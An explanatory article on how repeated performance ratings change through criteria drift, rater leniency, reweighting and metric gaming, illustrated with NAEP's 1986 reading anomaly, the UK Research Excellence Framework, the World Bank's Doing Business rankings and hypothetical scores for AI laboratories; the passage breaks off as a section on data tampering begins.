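# Metric gaming and criteria drift in repeated performance ratings

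## How a score can change when performance does not

In repeated performance ratings, reviewers score the same people, institutions or systems several times, usually at regular intervals, so that readers can compare the scores over time. Schools, hospitals and employers use them, as do people who follow the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Outside experts grade AI companies on scorecards, panels score safety research, and laboratories write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

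A higher score in a later round often reflects improvement, but a score also depends on the standard and the people who apply it, and both can change between rounds. Criteria drift is a change, written or unwritten, in what counts as meeting the standard. It can raise or lower a score, or hide a real improvement. Metric gaming is action by those being rated that raises their score without a matching rise in quality.

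### An everyday example and some terms

In a hypothetical school, pupils write an essay at the end of every year and teachers mark it out of 10. Marking the full set of essays once is a rating round. The construct is the quality that the marks should measure, in this case writing ability. Nobody can observe it directly, so the teachers judge two things they can see on the page, argument and spelling. Each of these is a criterion (publishers of indices often say "indicator"), and its share of the overall mark is its weight. If argument has a weight of 0.6 and spelling 0.4, an essay with 7 for argument and 5 for spelling gets 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2.

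Rater severity is how low a teacher tends to score compared with others who mark the same work. Statistical models can estimate it when enough teachers have marked the same essays. Rater drift is a change over the years in the marks one teacher gives to work of the same quality. The head of department can look for drift by slipping an unaltered essay from last year, called an anchor case, into this year's pile. If the essay got 6 last year and gets 7 now, the marking has probably become more lenient, but a single essay is weak evidence because the same teacher may give it 6 on Monday and 7 on Thursday.

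Score inflation is the amount by which a rise in scores exceeds the improvement in the performance the scores are meant to measure. Scores can be inflated even when performance improves. If marks rise by one point while pupils' writing improves by the equivalent of a third of a point, the other two thirds of a point are inflation.

### Six sources of a changed average

Suppose the average mark in this school rises from 6 to 6.5. The pupils may be writing better, as parents will assume. The school may have changed its criteria so that teachers no longer deduct marks for missing commas. It may have kept the same criteria but given more weight to argument, at which its pupils are stronger. New teachers who mark more generously may have joined, or the existing teachers may have become more lenient.

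An average score can change because the set of essays has changed. Five essays marked 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 average 6. If the pupil who wrote the weakest one moves away, the remaining four average 6.5, although none of them has improved. Scores may also rise because pupils have learned what pleases the markers, such as opening every essay with a memorized quotation, even if their writing is no better.

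Anyone can detect some of these changes from records, by comparing two marking guides or two sets of weights, or by checking which pupils sat the exercise. A shift in the teachers' private standards or the use of a memorised quotation doesn't appear in those records, so somebody has to look for it specifically. Several changes can also affect scores at once and in opposite directions. For example, a stricter new teacher can offset a year of progress, leaving the average unchanged.

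Changing the criteria is sometimes justified. A school that used to reward work simply for being long has good reason to stop. Its new scores will be a better measure of performance, but they won't be directly comparable with scores from earlier years.

### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Researchers who study organisations met this problem in the 1970s, when they measured the effect of a training programme as the difference between employees' average ratings of their workplace before and after it. In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager argued that such a difference can mix three kinds of change. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) reprints their definitions. Alpha change is a change in the state of what is being rated, which respondents report with a "constantly calibrated measuring instrument" and a constant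 idea of what they are measuring. In beta change, respondents keep the same idea but have recalibrated part of the scale. Gamma change is "a redefinition or reconceptualization of some domain", which means that respondents now have something else in mind when they answer.

*The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) gives plainer examples. If a rater gives some behaviour a 2 in the first round and the identical behaviour a 3 in the second, that is beta change. If "peer leadership" means one thing to the raters before a training course and another after it, that is gamma change, and the researcher can learn almost nothing by subtracting one score from the other. But an employer may run the course precisely so that all managers understand peer leadership in the same way before they evaluate their staff on it, in which case the redefinition is the intended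 result.

The same problem arises in medicine when patients rate their own health. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* includes an invented dialogue with a patient, Bill, who rated his pain 8 out of 10 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. Bill now thinks his first rating should have been 6. By his current standard, his pain fell by one point, but his recorded scores fell by three. The other two points are beta change. Gamma change also occurs. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* describes patients who had never considered bodily symptoms when they thought about depression, and whose idea of the illness changes during treatment.

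Recalibration can also make a successful programme look harmful. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Howard and colleagues encountered this in 1979 with a course designed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they said the course was beneficial. Howard's explanation was that they had adopted a stricter standard for being undogmatic. He called the effect "response shift" and proposed a remedy, the "then-test", in which participants also rate their earlier selves after the course, using their current standard. The difference between this rating and their rating of themselves after the course is the estimate of real change. The method depends on people remembering their earlier state accurately, which is difficult. A panel that re-marks old documents has an easier task because the documents have not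 changed.

Health researchers later added reprioritization, a change in the relative importance that people give to different parts of their lives. It is like a change in a score's weights, but it happens in the rater's mind. In practice, it is hard to tell from recalibration. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that what a statistical model registers as reprioritization may be recalibration that affected some items more than others, or the reverse. A panel that has come to care more about policy documents can produce much the same scores as one that has merely become more generous in rating them.

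To separate the three kinds of change, Bedeian and colleagues ask respondents in both rounds to rate every item twice, once for how things are and once for how they would ideally be. They argue that ideal ratings cannot, by definition, show alpha change, so a shift in them suggests that the scale or the concept has changed. They fit a straight line, Y = a + bX, that predicts each person's later ideal ratings (Y) from the earlier ones (X). If a is 0 and b is 1, the scale has not changed. If a is 1 and b is 1, every old 2 has become a 3 and every old 3 a 4. If b differs from 1, the respondent has stretched or squeezed the scale. The researcher then applies the same equation to the old rating of actual conditions and compares the result with the new rating. When the earlier and later ideal ratings hardly correlate, the method gives no usable answer, because the respondents may have changed the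 concept itself.

The available methods can give different results. Schmitt and colleagues tried three of them on 110 students who rated their instructor early in a course and again around the first examination, 49 straight after it and 61 in the class before it. The method based on ideal ratings showed little change of any kind. The method based on the then-test showed significant alpha change on two of the four scales and beta change on one. The third method, a statistical model that needs no extra questions, led to conclusions reasonably similar to those of the then-test method. The study covered one course, and a first examination may be too mild an event to change anybody's idea of good teaching. Still, the results differed by method even though the students and the questionnaire were the same.

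The typology also has a gap that matters when money or reputation depends on the ratings. Bedeian and colleagues identify alpha change by elimination, treating whatever remains as "real" once a researcher has ruled out beta and gamma change. A gamed increase would count as real by this method, because the pupil with the memorised quotation gets a higher mark from a teacher whose scale and idea of good writing have stayed the same. Holding the reviewers steady is therefore necessary but not sufficient for reading a rise as improvement.

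### A worked example

The sources of a change in score can be quantified. For example, a panel rates an AI laboratory's written safety policy and its testing of new systems, both out of 10. In the first round, the laboratory gets 6 for policy and 4 for testing. Each criterion has a weight of 0.5, so the overall score is 5.0.

By the second round, the laboratory has submitted new evidence, a new panel is scoring it, and the organisers have set the weights at 0.7 for policy and 0.3 for testing. The new panel gives 7.5 for policy and 4.5 for testing. The overall score is 0.7 × 7.5 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 6.6, a rise of 1.6.

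If the organisers also gave the new panel last year's evidence, and the panel scored it 7 and 5 where the old panel had given 6 and 4, every intermediate score would be available.

| Evidence | Panel | Weights (policy, testing) | Policy | Testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.5, 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Old | New | 0.5, 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Old | New | 0.7, 0.3 | 7 | 5 | 6.4 |
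| New | New | 0.5, 0.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| New | New | 0.7, 0.3 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Leniency explains 1.0 point of the rise, because the same evidence under the same weights goes from 5.0 to 6.0 when the new panel marks it. This figure does not depend on the weights, because the new panel marks one point higher on both criteria and the weights add up to 1. It does rest on the assumption that the panel is as generous towards the new evidence as towards the old.

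That leaves 0.6 for the weights and the laboratory's performance together. Changing the weights first raises the score from 6.0 to 6.4, and adding the new evidence then raises it to 6.6, so the weights account for 0.4 and performance for 0.2. If the new evidence is added first, under the old weights, the score stays at 6.0 because a half-point gain on policy cancels a half-point loss on testing. Changing the weights then raises it to 6.6, so the weights account for the full 0.6 and performance for none of it.

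Both calculations are correct. The remaining rise has three parts:

rise = (old weights × changes in criterion scores) + (changes in weights × old criterion scores) + (changes in weights × changes in criterion scores)

Each bracket is a sum over the two criteria, and the "old criterion scores" are the new panel's 7 and 5. The brackets come to 0, 0.4 and 0.2. The last 0.2 arises only because the laboratory improved on the criterion that gained weight and slipped on the one that lost it. It belongs to both causes jointly, and in each route it counts towards whichever cause comes second. An analyst can adopt the convention of splitting it equally, which gives 0.5 for weights and 0.1 for performance.

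This laboratory got better at one thing and worse at another, so whether it improved overall depends on how much each matters. It improved slightly under the new weights and not at all under the old ones. If both criteria had risen by half a point, the joint term would have been zero and the order would not have mattered. Under either set of weights, at least 1.4 of the published 1.6 does not reflect the laboratory's performance.

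A reader who has only the published scores cannot tell whether the laboratory improved or the new panel was more lenient. If both sets of weights and all four criterion scores are public, the reader can apply the old weights to the new scores and get 6.0, a full point above the first round's 5.0. In the example, that point comes entirely from leniency. But if the new panel were exactly as strict as the old one, and would again give last year's evidence 6 and 4, the laboratory would have truly gained 1.5 on policy and 0.5 on testing, and the point would come entirely from performance. The published table would be identical in both cases. To distinguish them, the reader needs the new panel's marks for the old evidence, which are available only from an anchor case or an equivalent check. If the organisers publish only the overall scores, the reader cannot even separate out the effect of the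 weights.

If the new panel in the same example were one point stricter than the old one on both criteria, with the laboratory's work and the new weights kept as they were, the panel would give the new evidence 5.5 and 2.5. The overall score would then be 4.6, and the laboratory would appear to have declined by 0.4.

Even the 0.2 for performance measures only the difference between two sets of evidence, as one panel sees them. If the laboratory has hired a better writer for its policy document but has not changed its practice, the gain on policy is gaming, and rearranging the sum will not reveal that.

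### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two sayings dominate discussion of how measures go wrong. The first to appear in print was Goodhart's law, from the British economist Charles Goodhart's *Problems of monetary management* (1975). *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) quotes his wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The entry *Goodhart's Law* in FORRT's glossary of open research attributes the better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern, who published it in 1997 in an article on audit in British universities.

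Goodhart's law originally concerned central banks, which in the early 1970s began to guide policy by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. *Goodhart's law (2018)*, an unsigned first-person account on a central-banking blog, reports that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The account describes the law as a throwaway line based on limited observation. It also says, as the popular version does not, that authorities like to see their targets met and may therefore overlook manipulation when they notice it.

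Hennessy and Goodhart have since modeled this idea mathematically. A statistician derives a scoring formula from unmanipulated data and publishes it. The people being scored can then alter their data, at a cost that grows with the square of the alteration. Each of them alters an item by β/c, where β is the item's weight in the formula and c sets the cost of altering it, and this adds β²/c to the score. Gaming therefore concentrates on the items with the most weight. If the laboratory above could game its policy score in this way, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 would nearly double the inflation from that criterion, from 0.25/c to 0.49/c. A statistician who knows the costs can subtract the expected inflation from everyone's score, but reviewers outside the model rarely know them. Even with this correction, people still bear the cost of manipulation that gains them nothing.

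Campbell's law comes from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), in which the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about government statistics. He argued that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to track. In Chicago, he wrote, people trusted the census but distrusted the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought this was because jobs, money and power depended on votes, whereas until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. He called his evidence predominantly anecdotal.

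Both laws assume that somebody wants the number to move, but scores also drift when nobody does. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, an earlier work by Campbell and Stanley, lists 12 common threats to valid inference. One of them, "instrumentation", is a change in the measuring device or the observer. Athabasca University's teaching page *Instrumentation* gives the example of a recording device that becomes better at detecting some behaviour as an experiment goes on, so later counts are higher even though the subjects' behaviour has not changed.

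Human observers can also drift from a standard without meaning to. In a laboratory study, Taplin and Reid trained people to record behaviour and then had them collect data. They told some that nobody would check their work, others to expect random checks, and others to expect checks on particular days. Reliability dropped sharply in all three groups as soon as training ended. The group that expected checks on particular days was more reliable on those days than immediately before and after. Lower reliability does not necessarily raise or lower the average score, since errors can cancel out. But these observers had moved away from the standard they had just learned, and the people they were watching had not caused this.

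## Changes in the written criteria and in what is submitted

Organisers of a repeated rating usually change the rules between rounds. They add, drop, merge, tighten or reword criteria, and change which work the reviewers see. In most cases, an outsider who has both versions of the rules can predict whether the average score will rise or fall.

### Which way each change moves the average

Adding a criterion moves the average towards the score on that criterion. Suppose an AI laboratory scores 7 out of 10 on each of three equally weighted criteria, and the organisers add a fourth, on protection for whistleblowers, where it scores 3. Its overall score falls from 7 to 6. New criteria will usually lower scores, because organisers tend to add things that people have neglected. If the laboratory then writes a good whistleblowing policy and scores 7 for it, its overall score returns to 7. The published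 scores would suggest a lapse and a recovery, even though the laboratory never got worse at anything.

Dropping a criterion raises the average score if those being rated did badly on it and lowers the average if they did well. Organisers may drop a high-scoring criterion because everybody meets it, or a low-scoring one because hardly anybody supplies evidence for it.

The effect of merging criteria depends on how the organisers combine them. If two yes-or-no criteria are independent and 60% of companies meet each, then 36% meet both and 84% meet at least one. Requiring both in the merged criterion therefore lowers the average, while requiring either one raises it. In practice, companies that meet one criterion often meet the other, which makes both effects smaller.

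A stricter criterion lowers the average only through cases that met the old criterion but fail the new one. If eight of ten companies publish a safety policy and three of those have had an outsider review it, a new requirement for outside review cuts the pass rate from 80% to 30%, because the five companies with unreviewed policies now fail. Results for the other five don't change.

Rewording a criterion can unpredictably make it easier or harder to meet. For example, a company that uses a system internally for months before testing and releasing it could meet the criterion "tests its systems before release" but fail the similar-looking "tests its systems before use".

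The rules on submission matter as much as the criteria. If a pupil has written four essays worth 4, 5, 7 and 8, the average is 6, but it rises to 7.5 if the school asks only for the best two. Asking for fewer pieces raises the average, provided that people can tell which of their work is best. Requiring everybody to take part lowers the average if the weakest could previously stay away.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

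Scores can also move after changes that few people would call a change of criteria. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests national samples of American 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds so that the public can follow their attainment over decades. Between 1984 and 1986, the average reading score fell sharply for 17-year-olds, fell less for 9-year-olds and rose slightly for 13-year-olds (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). The falls far exceeded anything NAEP had recorded since 1971, according to Mazzeo and von Davier in *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*. Reading scores had moved slowly until then. NAEP reports an average for 17-year-olds of 285 in 1971 and 289 in 1984, on a scale from 0 to 500.

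NAEP officials did not believe the result. NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, explained to Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, that the 13-year-olds' reading scores and the scores in other subjects looked normal, and that neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar fall in their own tests. His staff looked into sampling, statistical procedures and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which had happened on a day of testing. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out a combination of small changes to the assessment, and they could not estimate the effect of such changes from the existing data.

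The 1986 test differed from the 1984 test in many ways. It repeated reading passages and questions from 1984 but grouped them into different clusters, so questions had different neighbours and positions. In 1984 the booklets combined reading with writing. In 1986 they combined it with mathematics and science and, for the oldest group, also with computing, history and literature. Each cluster lasted one to two minutes longer and contained more questions. Mazzeo and von Davier's list of changes includes the colour of the ink, the length of the printed lines, and how pupils marked their answers, which changed from circling an option to filling in an oval.

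Such details can matter because NAEP's statistical model assumes that a repeated question is as difficult as it was before. The model uses the questions pupils get right to estimate how well they read. If the designers move a question towards the end of a booklet, more pupils may get it wrong because they are tired or short of time, and the extra wrong answers would lower that estimate even if the pupils read as well as before.

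The US Education Department appointed a panel of 15 experts, chaired by Edward Haertel, and most of them blamed changes in the test's design. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*, reports that they also noted that the test was given 22 days earlier and had more background questions. The gap between strong and weak pupils was much wider in 1986 than in 1984, which suggested to them that the changes had hurt weaker readers most. They thought the 1984 average might also have been too high. New graduation requirements in 1983 may have raised the average for 17-year-olds by leading more of the weakest pupils to drop out.

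One panellist, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, disagreed, arguing that the declines were real and that schools had caused them, for example by teaching less phonics in the early grades. Haertel replied that curricula do not change fast enough to produce such a drop in two years. Neither side could prove its case from the 1984 and 1986 data, because both the pupils and the test had changed between those years.

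NAEP ran an experiment in 1988. At each age, it drew two random samples of pupils and gave one the 1984 test under 1984 procedures and the other the 1986 test under 1986 procedures. Both samples came from the same population in the same year, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the test or its procedures. Mazzeo and von Davier put the differences at 2 to 8 points (0.05 to 0.22 standard deviations), depending on age. For the two older groups, this effect was larger than any change in reading that NAEP had reported between 1971 and 1984.

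The final report was *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). According to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), it concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. If the 13-year-olds really did decline slightly, the new design must have produced their small recorded rise by raising their scores, while it lowered those of the 17-year-olds. Chall may have been right that reading declined somewhat, but a shift away from phonics would not have reversed itself within two years.

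The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much was due to question order and how much to the ink. Haertel, writing 30 years later, attributes much of the anomaly to the position of questions and their effects on one another, and adds that the reasons may never be fully understood. NAEP left 1986 out of its reading trend, so the published average for 17-year-olds goes from 289 in 1984 to 290 in 1988.

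The report's best-known sentence is "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The report also recommended that NAEP use a new question for long-range trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments. NAEP has since assumed that every change might matter until there is evidence that it does not. Few expert panels are as careful. A panel that moved its questionnaire to a new web form, or asked about governance before testing rather than after, would probably not think the change worth reporting.

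### The Research Excellence Framework, 2014 and 2021

NAEP draws its own samples of pupils. In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels grade the research of British universities, but the universities have a large say in what the panels see. Public funding depends on the grades. The panels gave the top grade, four stars or "world-leading", to 30% of the submitted work in 2014 and 41% in 2021.

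The overall result has three parts. For outputs, which are mostly publications, the four-star share rose from about 22% to 36%. For impact outside universities it rose from 44% to 50%, and for the research environment from 45% to 50%. (The funding bodies also changed the weights of the three parts, but that accounts for less than one of the 11 points.)

Most of the rise thus came from outputs, for which the submission rules had changed a good deal. In 2014 each university chose which researchers to enter and normally submitted four outputs for each. A review led by the economist Nicholas Stern recommended in 2016 that universities enter all their research-active staff. In 2021 they had to enter everyone with significant responsibility for research, but they submitted an average of only 2.5 outputs per full-time post, with between one and five per person.

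The lower number of outputs could by itself have produced nearly the whole rise. A department with 100 researchers might have submitted 400 outputs in 2014, of which 22%, or 88, received four stars. Under the new rule it needs only 250. If it leaves out its 150 weakest outputs, the same 88 make up 35% of the submission, close to the 36% the panels recorded in 2021. This is an upper limit, because no department can predict perfectly how a panel will grade its work.

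The rule on staff had the opposite effect. The number of researchers entered rose from about 52,000 full-time equivalents in 2014 to 76,000 in 2021, and many of those added were presumably people their universities would have left out under the 2014 rules. Because each person needed fewer outputs, the total number of outputs fell only slightly, from about 191,000 to 186,000.

Leaving out weak work raises the percentage of four-star outputs but cannot raise their number, which grew from a little over 40,000 to about 67,000. Staff numbers grew by nearly half over the same period, so four-star outputs per researcher rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9, a far smaller increase than in the percentages.

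That small increase is also hard to interpret. The lower limit on outputs will have forced some very strong departments to leave out four-star work, and the newcomers probably had less of it than the researchers universities selected in 2014. Both would hold the figure down, so it may equally hide a real improvement or more generous marking. The rules on outputs cannot explain why impact and environment rose by five or six points. British research may have become more useful and its departments better run, universities may have learned to write better case studies, or the panels may have become more lenient. To find out, the 2021 panels would have needed anchor cases from 2014.

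The rules could explain most of the rise in outputs, but nobody can tell from the published totals whether they do. The break in the series does not make the reform a mistake, because the new rule made it much harder for a university to improve its result by leaving out weaker researchers instead of improving its research.

### Saturation

In 2021 the REF panels placed 84% of all work in the top two of their four starred categories, up from 76% in 2014. This is an example of saturation, in which a scale becomes less useful for comparisons as more ratings reach the top.

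A yes-or-no criterion becomes less useful for ranking people as the share who meet it rises above half. If a share p of the people being rated meet the criterion, the chance that it distinguishes two of them picked at random is 2p(1 − p). That chance is 50% when half meet it, 18% when nine in ten do, and about 2% when 99 in 100 do. In the last case, the criterion adds the same amount to nearly everyone's score, so their ranking depends on the other criteria.

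A saturated criterion also hides further progress. The Educational Testing Service took over NAEP in 1983, and when it analysed its first reading results, many pupils had answered every question in their booklets correctly. Haertel's history quotes Beaton as saying that the planned method could not produce a score for these pupils. A pupil with full marks may read slightly or much better than the hardest question requires, and the answers are the same in both cases.

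Once most of those rated meet a rating's criteria, the organization that runs it has good reason to make the criteria stricter. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose, revised its indicators for 2025. But stricter criteria lower scores, so a reader who compares the two rounds will see a decline that results from developers having met the old criteria. If the criteria stay the same, scores level off near the maximum and those rated seem to have stopped improving.

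A criterion that everybody meets may still be worth checking. If a rating no longer includes a criterion for publishing safety policies, it will not show when companies stop publishing them. Organisers can remove such a criterion from the ranking and still report it separately.

### Fixed and moving standards

Zwick (1992) described this choice as one of NAEP's basic dilemmas, which is how to measure change in performance while responding to advances in the curriculum and in testing. The case for a fixed standard rests largely on NAEP's experience in 1986. Designers cannot reliably foresee which changes will matter, and Mazzeo and von Davier warn that later statistical corrections may only partly succeed. An organiser who revises the standard every round may therefore never have comparable scores from any two rounds.

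A test with fixed wording becomes outdated and may stop measuring what it was written to measure. NAEP's first mathematics objectives, published in 1970, included "slide rule computation", and its first reading objectives included the use of library card catalogues. Many questions in its long-term reading and mathematics tests dated from the late 1960s, and NAEP replaced several of them in 2004 because they referred to things that had changed. Its governing board suspended the long-term science test in the same period because much of the content was seriously out of date. An old question may become harder for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, as when a passage mentions an object that children no longer know. Scores can then fall even though the test, the marking and the pupils' ability have stayed the same.

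The two sides are partly answering different questions. The old test is needed to find out whether pupils read better than their parents did, but a current test is needed to find out whether they read well enough for the present. Similarly, an AI company may have better safeguards than it had three years ago and still fall further short of what its newer systems require. A single score cannot show both the improvement against a fixed standard and the shortfall against a moving one.

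NAEP has dealt with changing criteria by running two assessments. One has kept close to the old content and procedures, and NAEP updates the other as educational priorities and methods change. Haertel reports that the two trend lines do not quite match where they overlap. Running both is also expensive, and the older assessment has been the first to be delayed. By the time Haertel wrote, NAEP had postponed that assessment's 2016 round to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly for budgetary reasons.

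Most expert panels lack the resources for two parallel ratings, but they can choose when to make changes. Mazzeo and von Davier advise PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, to save changes that might alter what it measures for when it starts a new framework and trend line anyway. A panel that follows this advice would freeze its criteria for several rounds and then revise them all at once, ideally scoring the same cases under both versions in the year of the change. Readers would get one clear break in the series, with an estimate of its size. In a fast-moving field, however, the panel may spend a few years rating companies on criteria it already knows are out of date.

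## Changes in weights, formulas and grade boundaries

Organisers can keep every criterion as it was and still change the results by combining the scores differently. Most overall scores are weighted sums, like the essay marks and laboratory scores in the earlier examples. With scores x₁ to xₙ on n criteria and weights w₁ to wₙ, the overall score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose laboratory A gets 9 out of 10 for its safety policy and 3 for its testing, while laboratory B gets 5 and 6.

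| Laboratory | Policy | Testing | Weights 0.5, 0.5 | Weights 0.4, 0.6 | Geometric average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

With equal weights, A leads by half a point. Moving a tenth of the total weight from policy to testing puts B ahead, although neither laboratory has changed. If w is the weight of policy, A's lead is 4w − 3(1 − w), or 7w − 3, so B leads when w is below 3/7, about 0.43. Changing the weights can reverse the order only because each laboratory scores higher than the other on one of the two criteria.

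*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) reports that Canada and South Korea swapped places in a ranking of countries' AI development after a minor change to two of its weights. The news company Tortoise, which made the ranking, had set those weights at 0.11 and 0.06.

A criterion's weight can also differ from its influence on the ranking, and *Ratings and rankings* (2011) proposes a way to measure the difference. A saturated criterion has almost no influence, whatever its weight. Influence can therefore shift between rounds while the weights stay fixed, for example when the weakest laboratories catch up on policy.

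Some organisers let each reviewer choose the weights, as in the AI Safety Index, a scorecard of AI companies. Suppose two reviewers both give company A 9 for policy and 3 for testing, but one gives policy a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3, with the rest going to testing. Their overall scores are 7.2 and 4.8, with an average of 6.0. If the first reviewer is replaced by someone who gives the same scores but uses the second reviewer's weights, the average falls to 4.8. An expert may have good reason to give testing more weight for one company than for another, which a fixed formula would prevent. But readers can account for a change in weights only if reviewers write them down.

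### Averages and cut-offs

In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another. Organisers who think that a good policy should not make up for poor testing can use a geometric average, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. For two criteria with equal weights, this is the square root of the product. A gets √27, or 5.2, and B gets √30, or 5.5, so A, the unbalanced laboratory, loses its lead. A zero on any criterion makes the average zero.

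The choice of weights or averaging method may matter little for most cases in an index. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates countries' preparedness for the possibility of sentient AI, reports a correlation of 0.982 between its rankings under the two kinds of average (1 would mean an identical order). Countries moved by 1.13 places on average. Changing the weights of the two largest categories by 5 percentage points shifted at most two countries into a different tier. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) reports that weights and averaging methods matter for a few countries, particularly in the middle ranks, so a high correlation for the whole list can hide changes there.

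Many ratings convert the overall score into a grade. If grade B starts at 6, a laboratory that goes from 5.9 to 6.1 moves up a grade, while one that goes from 6.1 to 7.9 stays at B. Lowering the boundary to 5.5 would raise the grade of every laboratory between 5.5 and 6, whether that is one laboratory or half of them. Marking errors also matter most at the boundary, where a laboratory whose work deserves exactly 6 will score above or below 6 about equally often.

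In a ranking, every neighbour's score acts as a cut-off, so where scores are close together, a fraction of a point can change a rank by many places.

### Method changes in the Doing Business index

The World Bank's annual Doing Business report ranked economies, 190 of them in its later editions, by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Politicians followed it closely, and some governments designed reforms to improve their rank. For most items, such as the number of days needed to start a company, the Bank converted the raw figure into a score from 0 to 100:

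score = 100 × (worst − value) / (worst − best)

The Bank fixed the "worst" and "best" values in advance. For the time needed to start a company, the worst was 100 days and the best was half a day, so a country where it took 20 days scored 80. If the Bank had set the worst value at 50 days, the same country would have scored 61.

In its 2015 edition, the Bank began to rank countries by such scores instead of by the average of their percentile ranks on the different topics. Russia rose 30 places to 62nd in that edition, and Rohac (2014), in an opinion piece, doubted that the country's business environment had radically improved.

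The Bank also revised most of its topics in the 2015 to 2017 editions. Chile fell from 34th in 2014 to 57th in 2017 and then recovered to 55th, according to Scroll.in's *Amid charges of political bias*. Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, recalculated the ranking in a January 2018 blog post, *Doing Business*, using only the variables available for all five editions. With this method Chile fell by 5 places, compared with 21 to 23 in the published rankings. Sandefur and Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, used a fixed set of indicators and countries for 2006 to 2018 in *Chart of the Week #3*, and most of Chile's rises and falls disappeared.

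Romer had suggested in a newspaper interview that the changes, which hurt Chile's ranking under a left-leaning president, might have been politically motivated. He soon withdrew the suggestion, but the Bank arranged an external audit. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, compared the survey responses for Chile and 12 other economies with the published results and found no tampering in the 2015 to 2017 editions.

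They could also measure the effect of each revision, because the Bank had published the previous year's scores under both the old and the new method. Eight of the eleven major revisions lowered Chile's score on the topic concerned. A new checklist for access to credit cut its credit score from 68.8 to 50.0, while a new measure of insolvency law raised its insolvency score from 31.5 to 47.0. The revisions changed most other economies' scores as well. Relative to the average economy, they lowered Chile's overall score by 0.1 points in the 2015 edition, raised it by 0.1 in 2016 and lowered it by 0.4 in 2017. These changes look too small to explain a fall of 20 places, but Chile's rank depended on the countries with scores close to its own, and the revisions may have been more favorable to those countries than to the average economy.

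The Bank gave the auditors a reasonable justification for every revision. Morck and Shou still concluded that many sensible improvements had together made the index less useful, because users could no longer tell whether a score had changed because of reform or because of a change of method.

### India's 30 places

India rose from 130th in the 2017 edition to 100th in the 2018 edition, and its government attributed the rise to its reforms. Sandefur and Wadhwa tested this in *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India's Rise* (Center for Global Development, 2018) by splicing the old and new series. India's credit score for 2014 was 81.25 under the old method and 65 under the new one, so they multiplied its later credit scores by 81.25/65, or 1.25. On the spliced series India rose by only 5 places, a figure they corrected from 7 after a reader found an error in their code.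 Sandefur put the ranks at about 119th and 114th, according to The Quint's *Ease of Doing Business India Rankings Due to Changed Methodology*.

Splicing introduces other distortions because each country gets its own multiplier, which also enlarges any real gain it makes later. If India's credit score had risen to 85, its spliced score would have been 106 on a scale that ends at 100.

Shanta Devarajan, a senior director at the Bank, replied in the Center for Global Development's *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (2018) that the Bank had deliberately improved its method after wide consultation, and that India had carried out eight reforms in one year. Sandefur and Wadhwa had also suggested that adding countries to the sample had changed India's rank. Devarajan pointed out that the Bank had added only one country in four years, Somalia, which ranked last and so could not have affected India's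 position.

Sandefur, writing for the Center for Global Development, replied using the Bank's own figures. The Bank had since revised India's 2017 score from 55.27 to 56.05, which would have ranked India 123rd that year. The revision therefore accounts for 7 of the 30 places India gained.

The other 23 places are harder to attribute to a change of method, because the Bank introduced no major revisions in the 2018 edition and its corrected figures for the two years appear to be comparable. India rose by 23 places on the Bank's current method and by 5 on the spliced one, although each method was constant over the two years. The two methods count different things and weight them differently, so these figures don't fully support the think tank's headline, which credits method and not reform. Romer met the same difficulty with Chile, whose rank fell between the last two editions on his fixed method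 but rose on the Bank's.

### Altered data

A change of method applies a new rule to every country, whereas tampering changes the data for particular ones. In 2020 World Bank staff reported tampering of this kind in the Doing Business data, and the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

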